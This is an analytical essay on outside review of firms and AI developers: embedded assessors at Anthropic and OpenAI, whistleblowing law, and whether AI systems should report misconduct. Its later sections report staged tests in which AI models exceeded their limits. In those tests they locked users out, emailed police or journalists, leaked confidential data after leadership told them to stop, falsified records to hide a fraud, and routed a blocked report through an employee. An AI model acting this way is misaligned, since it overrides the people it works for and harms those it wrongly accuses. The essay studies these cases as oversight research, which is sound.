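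Suppose a plan sends 100 cases a year to each of three organisations and pays $500 a case. The first organisation reverses 60 refusals and the others reverse 40 each. If the average treatment costs $10,000, replacing the first organisation with one that reverses 40 would save the plan $200,000 a year. The organisation would lose $50,000 in fees, and the plan would not have to say why. When a state keeps the list and assigns the cases, the insurer can't replace an organisation this way, even though it still pays for the reviews.

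Who pays the reviewers therefore matters less when someone else assigns the cases. Regulators could test this by comparing reversal rates for similar cases. If organisations that depend on a plan for contract renewal uphold a larger share of refusals than organisations assigned by a state, the plan's control over which reviewers it uses is probably affecting their decisions.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

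An AI developer also has to deal with warnings about its own systems, such as an alert that an AI agent has tried to get round a restriction. The developer's employees normally decide what the alert means and whether to tell anyone senior. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who checks this kind of work with access similar to an employee's. Most assessors examine whether the company's monitoring catches what it should and whether its staff respond properly, rather than deciding individual cases.

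Embedded assessments are meant to give evaluators the access that Appeals Centre Europe lacked when it ruled on posts it had never seen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need access to internal systems, staff and documents, because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alert within an hour, while the logs show that many waited for days.

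The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. One person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, but they could not question the model involved or directly examine all the relevant data. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

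### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools in October. It supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

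OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of them, Apollo and Transluce, have published detailed terms. Apollo's are in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

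| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to four questions about whether models subvert control | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| What the company can redact | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
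| Other limits on publication | No company veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can prove it independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace.

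Apollo's rule about what employees tell it could hide the most useful evidence. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that her team closed 300 alerts one Friday without reading them. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as logs showing 300 closures in a minute. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

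Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

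Nightingale researchers have since warned that these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Von Arx's criticism came from the same group, so the warning isn't a second independent opinion, but the published terms support much of it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is useful when it gives the company time to fix a security hole before criminals read about it. But if a safety report comes out three months after a model's release, the people it might have protected will already have used the model. A fixed maximum delay would allow time for repairs without letting the company postpone bad news indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a time limit for developers to correct errors and request redactions.

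Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. It studies what happens inside AI models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but even if an assessor charges a flat fee, its owners could still gain a great deal from staying on good terms with a potential buyer.

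Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible assessors, but argues that the access terms fall short of what its chief executive promised in September. Anthropic's terms are stronger as written.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and gives METR fuller versions. METR's reviews are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn from private information and how much of it they can pass on.

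*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

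Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers learned this solely from a longer document, because they did the work before METR's team received employee-like access.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR changed some wording and improved a method after hearing from the company, but kept its conclusions. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company that has the power to silence it. The evidence would be stronger if the review had found a high risk, because Anthropic would then have had more reason to veto it.

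The public and private versions of the report also differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's own research. The public version said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it made the estimate sound further below two than it was.

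In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could state these conclusions freely but could not show most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

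The redactions may well be justified, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But they leave the public to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. They also show that a ban on vetoes protects less than it appears to, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, which could include almost everything an embedded assessor sees.

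A company can also change its report while an outsider is reviewing it. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Each review had an appendix explaining how the two differed. Readers can therefore check whether the reviewers became more favourable because the company improved its argument or for some other reason.

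### Where a serious finding goes next

An assessor who finds a serious weakness has to tell someone with the power to fix it. Charnock and colleagues set out four options.

Without a formal procedure, the evaluators report to the company, which decides what to do. METR's first pilot at Anthropic seems to have worked this way. This was enough for the weakness that Anthropic repaired within a day, but METR would have had no agreed next step if the company had refused.

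A company can instead make a senior employee responsible for receiving the findings and overseeing the response. This prevents a warning from staying with the team whose work it criticises. But that employee may want to play down an expensive problem, or may lack the authority to make other executives pay for the fix.

Evaluators could take serious or unresolved findings to the board or another oversight body. Directors can overrule executives, but they will only be willing to if they are independent enough. Reporting to senior leaders also doesn't guarantee a prompt response. Danske Bank's executives, for example, were slow to act on the warnings they received.

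The last option is to tell a government body, which may be able to investigate or order the company to act. Evaluators could send it a largely unredacted report, but only in cases such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety. Developers might be less willing to give evaluators access if they could report to government. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with reports to a senior employee and the board, then adding reports to government for the most serious unresolved cases as assessments mature.

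Under its agreement, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that only OpenAI uses, the committee will know about it but the public won't, so the committee's willingness to act matters more than anything in Transluce's public report.

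### Audits promised to the White House and required in Illinois

Governments have begun to ask AI developers for outside review. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presents its four assessments as meeting its own commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz. If these arrangements satisfy the accord, a company can meet its commitment with assessors it chose, on terms it agreed to.

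As OpenAI pointed out, embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the problem goes deeper, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI auditor therefore has to rely on judgement, without the kind of rules an accountant uses to check a company's books. The experiments with forensic experts and accountants suggest that the client's interests have most influence when reviewers rely on judgement. Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers could work out what good standards would look like.

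In Illinois, SB 315 requires large AI developers to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as Charnock and colleagues note. The annual audit checks whether a developer complies with a section of the law that also requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor may therefore be checking a company partly against commitments that the company wrote, just as Appeals Centre Europe checks platforms against their own rules.

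"Retain" normally means that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. If nobody else has a say in the choice, the law requires an audit but keeps the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. Illinois could copy external medical review by approving a list of auditors and assigning one to each developer, at the developer's expense.

### Does depending on access recreate the conflict?

The three arrangements leave the firm with different powers over its reviewers.

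| | Oversight Board | State-run medical review | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | Trustees, after Meta helped choose the first members | The state or another independent body | The AI developer |
| Who pays | Meta, through a trust | The insurer | Varies; Transluce takes no fee |
| Who supplies information | Mostly Meta | The insurer and the patient's side | The developer |
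| Who can end the work | Trustees can remove members, but Meta can stop funding the board | The state can stop assigning cases | The developer |
| Who controls publication | The board | Mostly the state | The assessor, subject to redactions |
| Effect of a finding | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Binding | Advisory |

Embedded assessors have the least protection of any reviewers, though they see the most. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify METR under the independence rules for accountants.

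An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as much as for money. This weakens the argument supporters can make that METR is a nonprofit and Transluce refuses payment, so neither gains financially from a favourable report. Suppose an evaluator finds two serious faults a year at a developer and hopes to stay for another four years. If a harsh report raises by 25 percentage points the chance that the developer will end the arrangement immediately, publishing it means finding two fewer faults on average, out of a possible eight. An evaluator who cares only about safety might therefore soften the report, get the current fault fixed quietly and keep its access. The public would then think the developer was safer than it is.

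The objection is therefore right that moving review outside the company does not remove the conflict, but outside reviewers can still be useful. METR found weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had missed, and it disagreed with the company in public even though Anthropic could have stopped it from doing so. However, outsiders can see only the criticisms that were published, not any that evaluators decided not to make. A company can also choose when to invite evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect a good result.

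Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The two are more alike in their working arrangements than in their authority. The US bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. The law gives those inspectors their access, and neither a bank nor a power company can remove them for writing a harsh report.

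Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, so that they don't grow too close to the staff, and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Both measures have drawbacks in a field with few experts. A new evaluator needs time to learn a complicated system, and a long wait may discourage good people from doing the work. Neither measure stops a developer from ending the arrangement.

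A guaranteed term would deal with that more directly. If the developer in the example could not end access for two years after any report, a harsh report would put only the last two years at risk, and the average loss would fall from two findings to one. The agreement could also require the developer to give public reasons whenever it ended an assessment early, much as EU banks will have to explain to their supervisor why they removed a compliance officer. Ending access would then draw attention to the report the developer disliked.

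## Whether staff and AI systems should report failures outside the firm

An AI developer can end an outside evaluator's access, but its own employees work there every day and may be the first to notice that a reviewer has ignored a serious case. At the insurer, the front-line reviewer knows that the joint burst and that her manager refused the claim anyway. She can tell someone above him, tell an outside authority or say nothing. An AI system that reads the same file could in principle do any of these.

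Research on corporate misconduct gives some idea of which reporting route works when the person responsible does nothing. It does not show which route is faster, because the two best-known studies did not measure how long each took.

### Internal hotlines

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US firms, using data from a company that provides such systems. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. In an early version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

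A busy hotline does not necessarily mean that a firm is badly run. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) interprets a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

But the hotline itself may do little to prevent lawsuits, since good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Firms with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*.

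Fines and lawsuits also measure what misconduct costs the firm, not the harm it does. Suppose the insurer's reviewer reports her manager through the hotline. The insurer could reopen the claims he refused, or it could move her to another team and make the files look in order. It might not be sued in either case, and both outcomes would then count as successes in the data.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on hotlines in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it considers the usual situation. It warns that a hotline can make a firm look compliant while misconduct is widespread. The experiment cannot reproduce the risks to a real career, but it is a useful check on the field data because researchers rarely see what a firm does with a report.

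### Who exposed corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, approached the question from the other end. They started with frauds that had become public and worked out who had exposed them. (The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2010.)

The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against US firms with at least $750 million in assets. After removing suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 alleged frauds. Almost all such cases settle without an admission, so some may have been mistakes or negligence. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light. They then excluded the cases revealed by the firm's own management or board, which left 152.

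| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, and more than twice as many as the SEC, which polices the stock market. Dyck and colleagues say this is partly because employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outside investigators have to look for it. Supporters of in-house review claim the same advantage for employees, but here it helped the public only once the information got out.

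The case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, shows how much a warning's effect depends on who receives it. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* as the whistleblower because its reporting started the scandal. Many people give that credit to Sherron Watkins, an executive who warned the chairman about the accounts.

Dyck and colleagues' study cannot show that outside reports work better than internal ones, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that firms stopped before they became public. They say their figures greatly understate what internal controls prevent. Stubben and Welch mostly studied problems that firms could still contain, while Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that firms had failed to contain. Both sets of results are consistent with reporting internally first and going outside if the firm does not act.

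### What it costs to report

In the fraud study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost many of their former duties. Employees did not identify themselves individually in 45% of the cases they exposed.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found career harm in 43% to 57% of its cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers were anonymous, but the researchers sampled from public lists of notable cases, and people who stay anonymous are less likely to become notable. Over time, the whistleblowers tended to report to more independent, external recipients.

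Outside reviewers can also lose work when they report failures. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors who worked for a fraudulent company but did not expose it.

Financial rewards can lead people to report fraud despite the personal risks. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. By contrast, they found no evidence that the legal protections for employees introduced in 2002 had any effect, although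 they had only about two years of data after the change.

The insurer's reviewer could not expect such a reward, because the False Claims Act covers money taken from the government, not from householders. A reviewer at a Medicare Advantage plan might have a better chance of one.

### Where employees can take a report

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive lets employees report internally first or go straight to a public authority. Either way, it protects them from retaliation if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, organisations with at least 50 staff must have an internal reporting channel. Whoever receives a report normally has three months to say what they have done about it. The directive protects employees who go to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when earlier reports have led to no suitable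 action or the public is in imminent danger.

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and one wrongly refused claim might be only a contract dispute. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. But the EU postponed the Act's rules on human oversight, so an employee who finds that nobody is really overseeing a high-risk system may not yet have a breach of those rules to report.

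American law favours outside reports in some areas. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of large penalties, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. The Dodd-Frank Act gives whistleblowers the strongest protection against retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers had told senior managers about suspected violations but lost his job before he told the SEC, so the Act did not protect him. A weaker law protects some internal reports, but the ruling gives employees who know the law a reason to report to the SEC early.

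The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who report inside or outside the firm. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them at work or authorised investigators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. They need not show a report to any director or officer accused in it.

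Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical of the law overall but welcomes the internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights. The most obvious limit is the type of danger the law covers. It protects employees who report a breach of the law or a "catastrophic risk", which Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, summarises as a threat to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or injured fewer than 50 people, so an OpenAI investigator who had gone to the authorities about the shooter's account would probably have had to rely on other laws. The anti-retaliation rules also apply mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so they leave out most people who review escalated cases.

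In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to their employer, a regulator or Congress.

Whether an employee should report internally first depends on who would receive the report. Suppose a firm fixes seven out of ten reported faults within two weeks, while a regulator takes six months. An employee who waits 30 days before going to the regulator gets most faults fixed much sooner, and delays the other three by only a month. But if the person who receives the report is responsible for the fault, they have 30 days to delete the evidence. Waiting also achieves little when executives are slow to act on a warning, as they were at Danske Bank.

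### When an AI system is the first to notice

As AI systems do more of a firm's work, fewer employees will see the details that used to alert them to wrongdoing. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies, gives the example of an AI agent that, while improving training code, discovers that the person who assigned the task has let an outside account read unreleased models and switched off the security alerts. Other employees may have no reason to open the file that shows this. The essay proposes that companies give such agents a reporting channel and train them to use it.

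AI may also make misconduct easier to order. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments in which people were more likely to ask an AI agent than a human one to cheat for profit, and the AI agents were more likely to obey. Purcell and colleagues then studied cheating that harmed a charity, and concluded that observers who could report it can limit the harm. This is a reason to keep people able to see what AI agents do, whether or not the agents can report anything themselves.

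### Tests in which models contacted outsiders

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would sometimes contact outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. In tests where the model found evidence of serious misconduct by its users, had command-line access, and was told something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. These conditions were artificial, but many businesses give an AI agent wide access and tell it to be proactive.

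*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers on a range of staged misconduct and found that the rate of outside reporting varied widely among them. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. A firm can therefore change how often its AI system reports misconduct by rewriting the instructions for an unrelated task, without mentioning misconduct.

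The same model can also react differently to the same evidence. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which a model had to improve an email to investors and found a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes just improved the email.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly varied behavior in a simulated fraud. A founder who was closing a company had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to tell investors that only $180,000 remained. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices and removed the payment from the records. In another, it refused. In a third, it sent the notices, then found stronger evidence and told the company's lawyer. It later warned investors from the founder's laptop,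 after he had told it to stop.

Another of their scenarios was set in a fictional version of an AI company. A model working as an office assistant found that the company's public safety claim was probably false. The company said its new model resisted an attack that used 150 examples, but in an older test it had failed at 15. Leadership reviewed the concern and told the assistant to drop it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, and the model itself sent confidential information outside the company in nine of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did.

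The count leaves out cases where a model helps a person report outside the firm. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a junior employee the evidence, told her which outside channels she could use and helped her word a post that would not look like whistleblowing. It also warned her that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to take that risk.

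In the fraud scenario, the models tampered with company records in 119 of 260 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so their totals don't estimate how often such failures happen in real offices. But a firm that worries only about an AI system leaking its secrets may overlook the risk that the system will help an employee hide a fraud.

### What the developers' rules say

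Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both discourage models from reporting to outsiders on their own initiative.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that reporting severe misconduct to an outsider could be right in principle, once Claude has exhausted other options, but for now it asks Claude to rule this out unless someone has authorised it. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may raise concerns, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

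OpenAI's Model Spec was blunter. The version in force during the summer tests told models not to pursue goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)", as Lynch and colleagues quote it. The *Model Spec* (2025) also told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduced a version that calls for more judgement within the limits of human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar in substance to the previous version. One new section tells models to flag evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and any disagreement with decisions. Another addition tells them not to get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which seems to rule out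 coaching an employee to send what the model may not send itself.

An AI system's behaviour can differ from its rules on reporting. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.7 still sometimes reported an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm, which Anthropic called unintended. Anthropic advised against giving such models both powerful tools and information that could reasonably look like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. A model working in an insurer's claims system or on a bank's alert queue could easily have both.

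### False accusations and implicated managers

An AI system often has only part of the relevant information. *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes a hypothetical monitoring system that detects that someone has removed three safety tests with the comment "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage, but the records show that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones. If the system had reported the change before checking, it would have accused an honest engineer, whereas a human colleague could have asked her about it informally.

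Mistaken reports are a greater risk with an AI system because it can repeat the same mistake at many firms. Anthropic's constitution notes that Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices, because so many people send it similar requests. Suppose copies of one model find the same suspicious pattern at 1,000 companies, and 950 of them have an innocent explanation. If one copy misreads the pattern, the others probably will too, so the model would wrongly accuse 950 companies, while a human whistleblower who made the same mistake would accuse one.

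People can also deceive an AI system. An employee with a grudge could plant a forged memo where the system will find it. A thief could plant evidence of a crime along with a fake regulator's address, and the system might send the company's secrets to the thief.

The argument for reporting outside the firm starts from cases in which everyone inside who could receive the report has a reason to bury it. If the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are right, OpenAI's investigators raised their concern and the company's leaders rejected it. In that case, an AI system that could report only to the same leaders would have added nothing. Both developers' rules permit the system to refuse to help. Refusing keeps it from taking part, but the victims remain uninformed and the wrongdoer can give the task to a person or another model.

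The objections are strongest against letting a model decide for itself whom to contact. They are weaker against reporting in general, because a mistaken report does much less damage if the recipient checks it before acting and keeps it confidential until then.

### A recipient agreed in advance

A firm could therefore name an outside recipient before anything goes wrong and allow its AI system to write to that recipient and no other outsider. The recipient might be a regulator, a retired judge or, at an AI developer, an embedded assessor. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, the model could see an outside audit team but had no permission to contact it. With an agreed channel to that team, it would not have needed to involve the junior employee.

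A fixed address would also stop the thief with the fake regulator from receiving reports. The thief could still trick the system into sending a false report, but it would go to someone with a duty of confidentiality.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month, 20 of which involve serious misconduct. The agents report 15 of these, and also wrongly report one in every 10,000 of the rest, or about 100. If all 115 reports went to the police, only about one in eight would be right. If the named recipient spent three hours checking each report, the work would take 345 hours a month, enough to occupy two or three people. If they dismissed 95 of the false reports and one of the true ones, they would pass on 19 reports, and about three in four would be right.

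The recipient of a report needs access to the original records to check it properly. A summary written by the AI system would repeat the system's misunderstandings, and a file prepared by the firm could leave out the evidence.

The agreement would also have to specify when a report goes outside the firm. Reports could go to an internal office first, then automatically to the outside recipient if the office has not resolved them within 14 days. Reports about anyone in that office, or about an executive above it, would go outside immediately. The AI system would then apply a rule instead of judging whether its own managers were corrupt. However, someone accused of misconduct might still learn of an internal report in time to act.

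*AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that an AI system may need a private workspace to record evidence without alerting the suspect. Because a misaligned system could use the same space to plot against its developers, the essay recommends keeping it visible to the people who review reports and to other monitoring systems. But if the company runs those monitors, a senior executive might also be able to read the evidence. The outside recipient could hold a copy so that the evidence is harder to destroy.

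The law hardly addresses automated reporting of misconduct. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) asks whether the EU directive protects an engineer who sets up a system to report misconduct automatically, as it protects one who reports it in person. It also asks who is liable when the system wrongly discloses information. An AI system cannot be fired, but its developer can retrain it if it reports too much, and laws against retaliation were not written with that in mind.

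Firms have little reason to adopt this design voluntarily, since a report could cost them money. A firm that did adopt it might choose a recipient who rarely acts, much as factories in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the recipient. It could also have the recipient occasionally plant invented cases in the firm's files, some showing misconduct and others with an innocent explanation. The results would show how often the system missed wrongdoing or accused the innocent, and would make it easy to see a sudden drop in reports after the firm retrained its model.
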